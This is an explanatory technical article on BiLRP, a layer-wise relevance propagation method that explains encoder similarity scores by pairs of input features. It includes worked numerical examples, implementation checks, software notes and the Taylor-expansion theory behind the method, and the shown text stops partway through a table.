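# BiLRP: Explaining a Similarity Score by Pairs of Input Features

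## What BiLRP explains and what it is built from

BiLRP is a method for explaining why a neural network gives two inputs a high or low similarity score. Search engines and photo libraries often compare items by passing each one through a network and computing a single score. BiLRP produces a table with one entry for every pair of input features, one from each input, where a feature is a pixel, a patch of pixels or a word. Positive entries mark pairs that together raised the score, and negative entries mark pairs that together lowered it. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* as an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that explains the output of a classifier.

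BiLRP's developers wanted to check a similarity model before anyone builds on it. Collecting test data for this is awkward because a human labeller would have to inspect many pairs of items and put an exact number on each. Picking the model that does best on some related task is easier, but a model can do well on a test for bad reasons. *Making ML models more transparent*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the developers work, gives an example with VGG-16, an image classifier whose inner layers can also be used to compare pictures. VGG-16 correctly scored an image and its rotated copy as similar, but BiLRP traced the score to a small circle in the centre of the picture, which rotation leaves unchanged.

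### Encoders, embeddings and similarity scores

The network in such a system is an encoder. It turns an input x into a list of h numbers, the embedding of x, written φ(x). A second input x' goes through the same encoder and comes out as φ(x'). The similarity score is the dot product of the two embeddings:

y(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩ = φ_1(x) φ_1(x') + … + φ_h(x) φ_h(x')

The score is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions of the two embeddings. For example, the embeddings (2, 1) and (3, −1) have a score of 6 − 1 = 5.

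The dot product of two embeddings depends on the size of their numbers as well as on how well they agree. Cosine similarity removes the effect of size by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings (the length is the square root of the sum of squares), which gives a value between −1 and 1. A table that splits the dot product therefore also splits the cosine similarity if every entry is divided by the product of the two lengths. This treats the lengths as constants, although they too depend on the inputs. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to image transformers, makes the same choice because scaling an embedding up or down leaves the cosine unchanged, so an explanation that passed through the division would produce shares that add up to zero.

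Image retrieval is an everyday use of similarity scores. A shop encodes every photograph in its catalogue once and stores the embeddings. When a customer uploads a picture, the system encodes it and ranks the catalogue by similarity score. The encoders in *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) include Meta's Perception Encoder, which turns a 336 × 336 pixel picture into 1,024 numbers, and Google's SigLIP2, which turns a 384 × 384 pixel picture into 1,152. Text search works the same way. The baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) stores the embeddings of all documents, encodes each query as it arrives, and sorts the documents by dot product. It first scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. In both kinds of search, the user gets a ranking but can't see which part of the query matched which part of the result.

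### The score as a sum over pairs

For a very simple encoder the trace is easy to recover. Suppose the encoder is a single matrix W with h rows and one column per input feature, so that φ(x) = Wx. Write W_i for column i. The embedding is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and multiplying out the dot product of two such sums gives

y(x, x') = ⟨Wx, Wx'⟩ = Σ_i Σ_i' ⟨W_i, W_i'⟩ x_i x'_i'

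Each term corresponds to one feature i of x and one feature i' of x', and the terms add up exactly to the score. Eberle and colleagues therefore take each term as the contribution of its pair. A term is large when both features have large values and the encoder maps them to similar directions. If the feature values are positive, the term is negative when the encoder maps them to opposing directions.

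Take a toy encoder whose three features are the counts of the words "bank", "loan" and "river" in a text, with columns W_bank = (1, 0), W_loan = (1, 1) and W_river = (−1, 1). Compare a text that contains only "bank" with two partners:

Partner "loan": y = ⟨W_bank, W_loan⟩ · 1 · 1 = +1

Partner "river": y = ⟨W_bank, W_river⟩ · 1 · 1 = −1

The word "bank" raises the similarity with the first partner and lowers it with the second, so its importance depends on the partner. If the partner contains both "loan" and "river", their contributions cancel and the score is 0. The contributions involving "bank" also sum to 0, as if the word had no effect.

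The usual explanation of a network's output is a heatmap, which gives one score to each feature of a single input. A similarity score can also be explained with a heatmap. *HiLRP*, for instance, starts from the cosine similarity between an image and its mirror image and attributes it to the pixels of the first image alone. For the linear encoder, the natural one-sided heatmap is the sum of each row of the table of pairs. Even two heatmaps, one of row sums and one of column sums, do not show which features match. Suppose the first text contains words 1 and 2, and the second contains words 3 and 4. One encoder sends words 1 and 3 to the first embedding position and words 2 and 4 to the second. Another encoder groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Under both encoders, each text has the embedding (1, 1), the score is 2, and every word gets a heatmap value of 1, even though the matches are entirely different.

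*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) gives a practical example of the same contrast. CLIP uses an image encoder and a text encoder to score the similarity between a picture and a caption. Methods that score features one at a time can attribute the similarity to parts of the picture or parts of the caption, while a method that scores pairs can connect a region of the picture with the phrase that describes it.

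### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Real encoders have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so their layers can't simply be multiplied together. BiLRP handles these layers with LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. That paper deals with ordinary image classifiers, with one input and one output to explain.

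In the forward pass, a neuron k multiplies the activation a_j of each neuron j in the layer below by a weight w_jk and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. In many networks it then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces a number for each class, for example f(x) for "cat".

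The backward pass starts from that number. The relevance of a neuron or feature is the share of the output that LRP credits to it, and the relevance of the output neuron is f(x) itself. From there the relevance moves down one layer at a time by the rule

R_j = Σ_k (q_jk / Σ_j q_jk) R_k

Here q_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, in the simplest case a_j w_jk. The fraction is j's share of the total contribution to k, and the outer sum adds up the relevance j receives from all the neurons it feeds. Suppose neuron k has relevance 3 and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1, for a total of 6. They receive 4/6, 3/6 and −1/6 of the relevance, which is 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The third input's contribution was negative, so the relevance it receives has the opposite sign to k's. At the pixels, positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

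In the example, the three shares add up to 3, the relevance of neuron k. The fractions for any one neuron always add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevance scores of the input features add up to f(x). This property, called conservation, can fail in practice. A neuron's bias contributes to its output but belongs to no input, so any relevance assigned to the bias never reaches the features. The fraction is also undefined when the contributions to a neuron add up to zero, and Bach and colleagues note that the simple rule needs adapting for that case.

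A heatmap can satisfy conservation exactly and still explain nothing. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a heatmap is conservative if it spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels, or if it gives all of f(x) to the first pixel. Whether a heatmap is informative depends on how the rule distributes relevance at each neuron, while conservation only ensures that the pixel relevances sum to f(x).

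BiLRP extends the same ideas to pairs of features. It outputs a pairwise relevance matrix with an entry R_ii' for each feature i of x and i' of x'. Conservation now means that all the entries add up to y(x, x'). Eberle and colleagues prove that this holds for ReLU networks without biases. To compute the matrix, BiLRP runs one LRP backward pass for each of the h numbers in each input's embedding and combines the results by multiplication.

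### Gradients and Taylor expansions

Bach and colleagues chose their sharing rules largely because the rules conserved relevance and gave sensible signs. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive the rules, and the tool they used also explains why BiLRP works with pairs of input features.

The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives a heatmap called Gradient × Input, which *Software for dataset-wide XAI* lists among the methods that the LRP framework can reproduce. A Taylor expansion uses slopes to rebuild a function around a chosen reference point. It starts with the function's value there and adds a first-order term for each feature, which is the slope times the distance between the feature's actual and reference values.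 The second-order terms correct for changes in the slopes. Some contain the product of two different features' distances, so they can belong to a pair of features.

A dot-product similarity score is a sum of products of the form u · v. When one of these products is expanded around the point where u and v are both zero, its value and both slopes are 0, so the whole function is in the second-order term that contains u and v together. Eberle and colleagues point out that explanation techniques for classifiers often assume the function is roughly linear close to the input, whereas a dot product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either embedding only while the other stays fixed.

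For a deep classifier, a good reference point is an input close to the original but without the evidence for the class, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding one for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by making a separate, much easier expansion at each neuron, and the sharing rules of LRP can be derived from these expansions. Montavon and colleagues kept only the first-order terms because most higher-order terms involve several pixels at once and are harder to assign to individual pixels. BiLRP keeps the second-order terms because they are the ones of interest when there are two inputs.

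### From 2015 to 2026

LRP was published in July 2015. Deep Taylor decomposition followed as a preprint that December and as a journal article in 2017. The preprint of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* appeared on 11 March 2020, and the journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. The two versions differ in their equation numbers and some of their experiments, so readers looking up a formula need to know which version is cited. The developers tried BiLRP on VGG-16 and on scans of historical astronomical tables. *Historical insights at scale* later studied a much larger collection of such tables.

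Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied BiLRP to text in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*. A transformer's attention layers use the input to compute weights that set how strongly each word draws on the others. Attention then multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the input, so the standard backward pass no longer conserves relevance. Vasileiou and Eberle restore most of the conservation by treating the attention weights, and the denominator in the layers that normalise activations, as constants during the backward pass. They attribute the small remaining gap to biases. With these changes, they analysed four text encoders, including BERT and SBERT.

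In August 2024, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues applied BiLRP to the image encoders CLIP, PubMedCLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They found similarity scores that depended on irrelevant features, such as text printed on X-rays. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in 2025.

Other recent work pursues the same goal with different methods. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) introduces PAIR-X, which matches features of two images at an inner layer of the network and then uses LRP to trace the matches back to the pixels. PAIR-X is mainly used to tell individual animals apart in photographs, but its explanations can mislead for species whose members have similar structure. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders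 with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues also criticise heatmaps that score features one at a time, and propose measuring interactions instead.

*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes XPLAINSIM, a ready-made package for explaining text similarity. Like BiLRP, it returns one number for each pair of words, but it computes these numbers from gradients averaged along a path between a reference input and the real one. The numbers add up to the similarity score only approximately.

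## Computing BiLRP step by step on a small network

A working LRP implementation already does most of what BiLRP needs. The journal version of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* sets out the whole computation in three steps:

1. Run x and x' through the encoder to get the embeddings φ(x) and φ(x').
2. For each embedding dimension m, run LRP from that dimension alone back to the input features. Do this for x and again for x'.
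3. For each pair of features, multiply their two scores for the same dimension, and add up these products over all dimensions.

Step 2 produces a score R_im for every feature i of x and every dimension m. A table of these scores, with one row per feature and one column per dimension, is the relevance factor of x, written F here. The other input has its own relevance factor F', with entries R_i'm. Step 3 then reads

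R_ii' = Σ_m R_im R_i'm, or in matrix form R = F F'ᵀ

where ᵀ stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The article also writes the method as a sum of LRP explanations:

BiLRP(y, x, x') = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x')

The symbol ⊗ means the outer product, a table of each score in the left-hand list multiplied by each score in the right-hand list. The developers derived BiLRP as a rule that passes relevance between pairs of neurons, and they proved that the three steps give the same matrix as that rule.

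The pass for dimension m starts from the embedding, with relevance φ_m(x) at position m and zero everywhere else. In pseudocode:

```
phi  = encode(x)                        # step 1
phi' = encode(x')

for m = 1, ..., h:                      # step 2
    s  = zeros(h);   s[m]  = phi[m]
    s' = zeros(h);   s'[m] = phi'[m]
    F[:, m]  = lrp(encode, x,  start = s)
    F'[:, m] = lrp(encode, x', start = s')

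R = F @ transpose(F')                   # step 3, a matrix product
```

The loop makes 2h backward passes, which is slow when the embedding is long. But the passes for x don't depend on x', so a search system could compute the relevance factor of a catalogue picture once and reuse it for every query.

Text needs one extra operation before step 3. A text encoder receives each word as a list of several hundred numbers, so the relevance factor has several hundred rows per word. Adding these rows together leaves one row per word and gives the same scores as computing the full matrix and then adding up its entries for each pair of words.

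### A network with two inputs and two outputs

The following encoder is small enough to work through by hand. It has two input features, two embedding dimensions and no biases, and the superscript + stands for ReLU:

a_1 = (2x_1 − x_2)^+

a_2 = (−x_1 + 2x_2)^+

Take x = (1, 1) and x' = (3, 2). Step 1 gives the embeddings:

φ(x) = (2 − 1, −1 + 2) = (1, 1)

φ(x') = (6 − 2, −3 + 4) = (4, 1)

The similarity score is y = 1 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 5.

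Step 2 uses LRP-0 here, so each feature receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, which is its weight times its value. For x' and dimension 1, the contributions are 2 · 3 = 6 and −1 · 2 = −2, with a total of 4. The starting relevance is also 4. Feature 1 therefore gets (6/4) · 4 = 6 and feature 2 gets (−2/4) · 4 = −2. This encoder has a single layer, so the pass ends there. In a deeper encoder the same sharing would continue down to the input, with a separate column for each dimension all the way. The four passes together give:

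| | F, dimension 1 | F, dimension 2 | F', dimension 1 | F', dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Each column adds up to the embedding number where its pass started. Step 3 multiplies the columns of F with the matching columns of F':

| Pair | From dimension 1 | From dimension 2 | R_ii' |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 and x'_1 | 2 · 6 = 12 | (−1) · (−3) = 3 | 15 |
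| x_1 and x'_2 | 2 · (−2) = −4 | (−1) · 4 = −4 | −8 |
| x_2 and x'_1 | (−1) · 6 = −6 | 2 · (−3) = −6 | −12 |
| x_2 and x'_2 | (−1) · (−2) = 2 | 2 · 4 = 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With a row for each feature of x and a column for each feature of x', the pairwise relevance matrix is

R = [15, −8; −12, 10]

and its entries add up to the score of 5. Both neurons are active for both inputs, so the encoder acts on this pair like a plain matrix. The entries therefore agree with the formula for linear encoders, ⟨W_i, W_i'⟩ x_i x'_i'. For the top left entry, W_1 = (2, −1) has a dot product of 5 with itself, and 5 · 1 · 3 = 15.

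BiLRP runs a separate LRP pass for each embedding dimension because the dot product only multiplies matching dimensions. A single pass from the whole embedding would save time, but the outer product of its results would also multiply relevance from dimension 1 with relevance from dimension 2. In this example, the single pass would give (1, 1) for x and (3, 2) for x', with outer product [3, 2; 3, 2]. The entries of this matrix add up to 10, twice the score, and none are negative.

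### What the entries mean

The entry 15 is the joint contribution of x_1 and x'_1 to the score. Neuron 1, which both features push up, contributes 12, and neuron 2, which both push down, contributes 3. Two features can have positive joint relevance by suppressing the same neuron, because the product of two negative scores is positive. The entry 10 for x_2 and x'_2 arises in the same way, mostly from neuron 2.

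The entry for x_2 and x'_1 is −12. In neuron 1, x'_1 has a positive weight and x_2 a negative one, and in neuron 2 the signs are reversed. The two features' contributions therefore have opposite signs in both dimensions, and each dimension subtracts 6 from the score. The entry −8 for x_1 and x'_2 arises in the same way.

The positive entries add up to 25 and the negative ones to −20. The largest entry, 15, is three times the whole score of 5, so it makes no sense to read it as a percentage of the score. The cancellation is this large because each neuron computes a difference between its inputs. The encoder adds a large amount for x_1, subtracts a large amount for x_2, and passes on the small remainder, but LRP-0 assigns both large amounts in full to the inputs. Step 3 then multiplies the large amounts from one input by those from the other. Some of the cancellation therefore depends on the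 choice of rule, and setting gamma above 0 reduces it.

A negative entry doesn't mean that two features, or the two inputs, are dissimilar. In the example network, x and x' have a cosine similarity of about 0.86, yet their matrix contains −20 of negative relevance. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), so their score is 0, the lowest this encoder can produce. In each embedding dimension, one of these two inputs has zero relevance, so every entry of their matrix is 0.

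A negative entry means that the two features together made the similarity score lower than the other pairs would have made it. The journal version likewise interprets the large amount of negative relevance for a pair of cluttered photographs, in which the model fails to match two cats, as a sign that several joint patterns contradict the score. Vasileiou and Eberle computed BiLRP explanations for all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard similarity benchmark and added up the relevance by part of speech. In one BERT model, pairs of a noun and the marker that BERT places at the start of every text had some negative relevance. The marker has no meaning of its own that could differ from the noun's, so these entries can only reflect how the encoder combines its inputs.

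An entry also doesn't predict how the score would change if a feature were removed. Setting x_2 to 0 changes the first embedding from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and raises the score from 5 to 8. Subtracting the row for x_2, which adds up to −12 + 10 = −2, would give only 7. The results differ because neuron 2's total falls below zero without x_2, and ReLU sets it to 0. BiLRP divides up the score that the encoder produced, with the neurons that were active for the original inputs.

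### Two quick checks for an implementation

The formula R = F F'ᵀ implies two properties that are easy to test on any encoder, including one whose correct explanation nobody knows.

Swapping the inputs transposes the matrix, because step 3 then computes F' Fᵀ, which is the transpose of F F'ᵀ. In the example the result is [15, −12; −8, 10]. The score is still 5, and the entry for each pair of features keeps its value.

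Two identical inputs must give a symmetric matrix with no negative entry on the diagonal. Here both relevance factors are the same, so the diagonal entry for feature i is Σ_m R_im · R_im, a sum of squares. Comparing x = (1, 1) with itself gives

R = [5, −4; −4, 5]

with a total of 2, which is the score of x with itself. The diagonal entries are 2² + (−1)² = 5. Entries off the diagonal can still be negative, even though the two inputs could not be more alike.

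These checks catch errors that treat the two branches differently. A common cause is mismatched LRP settings. Another is leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and makes two runs on the same input give different factors. Mixing up rows and columns in step 3 is also easy to spot, because the result then has one row per embedding dimension instead of one per feature.

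Neither check tests LRP itself. Any matrix multiplied by its own transpose is symmetric with a non-negative diagonal, so an implementation can pass both checks with meaningless factors. Conservation is a stricter test. Each column of F should add up to φ_m(x), and the whole BiLRP matrix should add up to y. The columns are worth checking first, because a wrong column shows which dimension and which input the error is in. Biases in real encoders leave a gap in these sums, so a copy of the encoder with every bias set to zero is a better test case. Its sums should match up to rounding and the effect of the small constant that many LRP implementations add to avoid division by zero. The example network needs that constant for the input (2, 1), where neuron 2 receives contributions of −2 and 2 and the fraction in the LRP rule becomes 0/0.

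### Software

The journal version notes that BiLRP can reuse existing explanation software, since steps 2 and 3 need only LRP passes and a product. It adds that another single-input method could replace LRP in step 2, but the result would no longer be a deep Taylor decomposition.

For image encoders the usual choice is Zennit, a Python library that works with the deep learning framework PyTorch. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the library replaces each layer's gradient computation with an LRP rule, so an ordinary backward pass returns relevance. The rules include LRP-gamma and the epsilon rule, which is LRP-0 with a small constant in the denominator. Users can assign rules layer by layer or pick a ready-made combination, and Zennit has built-in support for the VGG and ResNet families of image networks. Every part of the encoder, including its activation functions,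 must be a PyTorch module.

Zennit's documentation covers LRP for one input at a time, so the user has to write the loop over dimensions and the final product. Zennit uses the vector passed to the backward pass as the starting relevance. Many of the documentation's examples pass a vector of ones, which explains all outputs at once. For BiLRP, that is the shortcut from the whole embedding, and the scale is also wrong. Other examples pass a vector with a 1 at the chosen output and zeros elsewhere. This selects the right dimension, but every column of the relevance factor then sums to 1 instead of φ_m. In the example network, the matrix would become [6, −5; −7.5, 8.5], which sums to 2, the number of embedding dimensions. This matrix passes both quick checks, so the error is visible only in the sums. Multiplying the starting vector elementwise by the embedding corrects it.

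Kauffmann and colleagues, two of whom helped develop BiLRP, computed their explanations this way. They ran Zennit with its default LRP settings on encoders built on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, and published the full code for their results. Their code is a sensible starting point for BiLRP on images.

For text, Vasileiou and Eberle published the code for their 2024 paper as *xai similarity transformers*. It supports BERT, its multilingual version mBERT, SBERT and GPT-Neo, and runs in Python 3.11 through notebooks. It includes modified versions of these models, with comments marking the changed lines in the attention heads and normalisation layers. The BERT-based models also have a changed activation function. But according to the README, the BiLRP implementation is still "TODO", so users may have to write steps 2 and 3 on top of the modified models.

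The starting vector also differs here. The modified models adjust the gradients, so a backward pass returns slopes, which become relevance when multiplied by the input at the end. The pass should therefore start from 1 at dimension m. In the example, the slopes of a_1 are 2 and −1, and multiplying them by x' = (3, 2) gives 6 and −2, the correct column. Starting from φ_m would count the embedding value twice.

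Newer language models need LRP rules that this code doesn't cover. The LXT library (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), still under active development, provides LRP for LLaMA and many other transformers. It could run the passes in step 2 for an encoder built on one of these models, but the user would again have to compute the product.

XPLAINSIM is easier to use than any of these, because a single call explains a pair of texts, but its path-averaged gradients are not BiLRP scores. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, points out that XPLAINSIM's method and BiLRP both end by multiplying two matrices, one for each input. The two methods compute these matrices differently, so they can give different tables for the same pair of texts even when the code for both is correct.

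## Why the procedure works: second-order Taylor expansion

The three-step recipe assumes that the joint contribution of a pair of features equals the product of their LRP scores, summed over the embedding dimensions. For a linear encoder, this follows from multiplying out the dot product. For a deep encoder, Eberle and colleagues justify it with Taylor expansions, first of the whole similarity score and then of one layer at a time. The expansion of the whole score is exact for a simple class of encoders, but the layer-by-layer expansion needs an approximation and has drawn serious criticism.

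### Expanding the whole score

Choose a reference pair (x̃, x̃') and expand y around it, with all derivatives evaluated at that pair:

y(x, x') = y(x̃, x̃')
+ Σ_i [∂y/∂x_i] (x_i − x̃_i) + Σ_i' [∂y/∂x'_i'] (x'_i' − x̃'_i')
+ Σ_ii' [∂²y/∂x_i ∂x'_i'] (x_i − x̃_i)(x'_i' − x̃'_i') + …

The zero-order term on the first line belongs to no feature. The first-order terms on the second line belong to single features, and the cross terms on the third line belong to pairs with one feature from each input. The dots stand for all other terms, including second-order terms for two features of the same input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou et al., 2023) gives the general formula, in which every second-order term has a factor of ½. Each cross term appears twice in that formula, so the factor cancels in the expansion above.

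An explanation in terms of pairs of features requires every term of the expansion except the cross terms to vanish. This happens when the encoder is positively homogeneous and piecewise linear. Positively homogeneous means that φ(tx) = tφ(x) for every t > 0. Piecewise linear means that the input space divides into regions and the encoder acts as one fixed matrix within each. A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, and the network acts as the same matrix as long as the same neurons are active.

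Now take the reference pair (δx, δx'), where δ is a small positive number. Scaling an input by δ doesn't change which neurons are active, so the slopes at δx are the same as at x. The orders of the expansion then work out as follows:

- The zero-order term is y(δx, δx') = δ² y(x, x').
- The first-order terms for x each contain φ_m(δx'), which is δφ_m(x'). They add up to δ(1 − δ) y, and so do the first-order terms for x'.
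- The cross terms add up to (1 − δ)² y.
- The remaining terms are zero, because the slopes are constant within a region.

For the pair x = (1, 1) and x' = (3, 2) in the example network, whose score is 5, this gives:

| δ | Zero-order | First-order, both inputs | Cross terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.099 | 4.9005 | 5 |

The terms of the expansion sum to the score for every δ, and the cross terms approach the whole score as δ approaches 0. The reference can't be the origin itself, because every ReLU has its kink there and the slopes are undefined.

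In the limit, the contribution of a pair is

R_ii' = x_i x'_i' · ∂²y/∂x_i ∂x'_i'

This is Hessian × Product, named after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of a function. Computing it takes no second derivatives of the encoder. In the sum y = Σ_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x'), the first input appears only in the first factor and the second input only in the second, so

∂²y/∂x_i ∂x'_i' = Σ_m [∂φ_m(x)/∂x_i] · [∂φ_m(x')/∂x'_i']

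Hessian × Product therefore needs h passes of Gradient × Input for each input, followed by the same matrix product as in BiLRP. In the example network, the slopes are (2, −1) for the first output and (−1, 2) for the second, so the table of mixed derivatives is [5, −4; −4, 5]. Multiplying each entry by the values of its two features gives [15, −8; −12, 10], the same matrix that LRP-0 produced.

The entries add up to y by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Differentiating both sides of φ_m(tx) = tφ_m(x) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

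Σ_i x_i ∂φ_m(x)/∂x_i = φ_m(x)

Each Gradient × Input heatmap thus adds up to its embedding number. Summing the products of these numbers over m gives the dot product.

### Why only the cross terms survive

The second derivative of y with respect to two features of the same input is Σ_m φ_m(x') · ∂²φ_m(x)/∂x_i ∂x_j, which is zero when φ_m is piecewise linear. The preprint of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* assumes only positive homogeneity, which doesn't guarantee this, and the journal version adds piecewise linearity. For example, an encoder that outputs the length √(x_1² + x_2²) is positively homogeneous but curved. Near the origin its curvature grows like 1/δ while φ_m(δx') shrinks like δ, so the terms for pairs within one input don't vanish. These terms sum to zero by Euler's theorem, so Hessian × Product still sums to y. But it is no longer the whole expansion, because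 it omits terms that are individually nonzero.

Features within one input can interact even when the encoder is piecewise linear. For example, if an encoder's single output is min(x_1, x_2), the inputs x = (1, 2) and x' = (3, 2) have embeddings 1 and 2, so their score is 1 · 2 = 2. Hessian × Product assigns all of it to the pair x_1 and x'_2, the smaller feature of each input. It assigns nothing to x_2, although setting x_2 to 0 would reduce the score to 0. The interaction between x_1 and x_2 comes from the kink at x_1 = x_2, which an expansion inside one linear region misses. Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should divide the effect of an interaction among all the features involved. By that standard, Hessian × Product handles interactions between the two inputs well but interactions within one input poorly.

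The preprint also describes Hessian × Product as a special case of Integrated Hessians, which averages second derivatives along a straight path from a baseline to the input. The formulas in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) show that the two match only up to a factor. For a ReLU encoder without biases and a baseline of zero, the mixed derivatives are constant along the path, and the path weights average to ¼. Integrated Hessians therefore gives each cross-input pair a quarter of its Hessian × Product value, once in each order. These entries add up to half the score, and the other half goes to single features. In the example network, the pair x_1 and x'_1 gets 3.75 twice instead of 15. The relative sizes of the cross-input entries are the same in both methods.

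### What breaks the expansion

Biases are the simplest problem. Suppose the first neuron of the example network adds 1 to its sum before the ReLU. The embeddings become (2, 1) and (5, 1), and the score rises from 5 to 11. The slopes haven't changed, so Hessian × Product returns the same matrix as before, whose entries add up to 5. The other 6 comes from the lower-order terms, which don't belong to any pair of features. At the origin the neuron now outputs 1 for either input, so the zero-order term is 1, and the first-order terms add up to 1 for x and 4 for x'.

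A negative bias causes a different problem. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) points out that a neuron with a bias of −1 is inactive at the origin and has zero slope there, so an expansion around the origin describes a different linear region from the one that contains the input.

GELU, the activation function in BERT, breaks both conditions. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Its output is about 0.84 for an input of 1 and about 1.95 for an input of 2, so doubling the input more than doubles the output. The function is also curved. Vasileiou and Eberle handle GELU by passing relevance back in proportion to the layer's activations.

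Attention and layer normalisation are harder. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance in either. An attention head averages the token representations, using weights from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If the scores vary together with the representations, relevance appears or disappears in the head. They are likely to vary together, because the head computes the scores from those same representations. Layer normalisation divides the activations by √(ε + Var), where Var is their variance and ε is a small constant. Only a fraction ε/(ε + Var) of the relevance survives, which is about 1% if ε is 1% of the variance. The loss follows from Euler's argument, because rescaling the layer's input barely changes its output, so the sum of slopes times values is close to zero.

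Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the denominator as constants in the backward pass, as Vasileiou and Eberle later did for BiLRP. Each layer then acts as a linear map, so the ordinary LRP rule applies. The drawback is that tokens receive no relevance for their part in setting the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) contrasts this approach with AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the softmax and the scores behind it. The two approaches can assign different relevance to the same token, and conservation can't be used to choose between them.

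Vasileiou and Eberle tested conservation by comparing SBERT's embedding values with the summed input relevance on 300 samples from their sentence-similarity test set. The two were unrelated for Hessian × Product, but for BiLRP the relevance rose linearly with the embedding values. They traced the remaining gap to the model's biases by repeating the test with all biases set to zero.

### One layer at a time

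Hessian × Product relies on the slopes of the whole encoder at a single point. In deep networks these slopes are noisy and can change sharply between nearby inputs. Sixt and Landgraf add a geometric reason, which is that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each region may be tiny. BiLRP avoids relying on these slopes by using deep Taylor decomposition, which expands each layer separately.

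Suppose the backward pass has reached a pair of neurons, k in the branch for x and k' in the branch for x', and has assigned them relevance R_kk'. This number depends on the activations in the layer below in a complicated way, through the rest of the forward pass and the backward pass so far. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces that dependence with a simple relevance model:

R̂_kk'(a) = a_k a_k' c_kk'

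a_k = (Σ_j a_j w_jk)^+ and a_k' = (Σ_j' a_j' w_j'k')^+

The constant c_kk' makes the model equal R_kk' at the actual activations. At the embedding layer the model is exact, and c_kk' is 1 if k and k' are the same embedding dimension and 0 otherwise.

As long as both neurons are active, the relevance model is a product of two linear functions. BiLRP expands it around a point where both functions are zero, so the zero-order term is zero. Each first-order term is also zero because it still has one of the two functions as a factor. A product of two linear functions has no terms beyond the second order, so the second-order cross terms add up to exactly R_kk'.

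Many points make both sums zero, and the choice among them determines the rule. BiLRP starts from the actual activations and moves along the line

ã_j = a_j − t a_j (1 + γ · 1[w_jk > 0])

where γ is gamma and 1[w_jk > 0] equals 1 for a positive weight and 0 otherwise. The other branch has its own step length t'. Along this line every activation shrinks, and activations with positive weights shrink faster when gamma is above 0. Setting the sum for neuron k to zero gives

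t = Σ_j a_j w_jk / Σ_j a_j ρ(w_jk), with ρ(w) = w + γw^+

The cross term for j and j' is (a_j − ã_j) w_jk · (a_j' − ã_j') w_j'k' · c_kk', which equals t t' a_j a_j' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k') c_kk'. Putting in the values of t and t' and adding up the contributions from all pairs in the layer above gives the pair rule:

R_jj' = Σ_kk' [ a_j a_j' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k') / Σ_jj' a_j a_j' ρ(w_jk) ρ(w_j'k') ] R_kk'

A pair of neurons receives relevance if both neurons are active and some relevant pair in the layer above responds to them.

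In the example network with gamma = 1, the first output has weights (2, −1), so ρ gives (4, −1). For x = (1, 1) the weighted sum is 1 and the sum with ρ is 3, so t = 1/3. The reference point is (1 − 2/3, 1 − 1/3) = (1/3, 2/3), where the neuron computes 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Multiplying the distance from the reference point by the weights gives 4/3 for x_1 and −1/3 for x_2. These are the x factors of the cross terms. The same steps for both outputs and both inputs give:

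| Output | Input | Step length | Reference point | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = (1, 1) | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 4/3, −1/3 |
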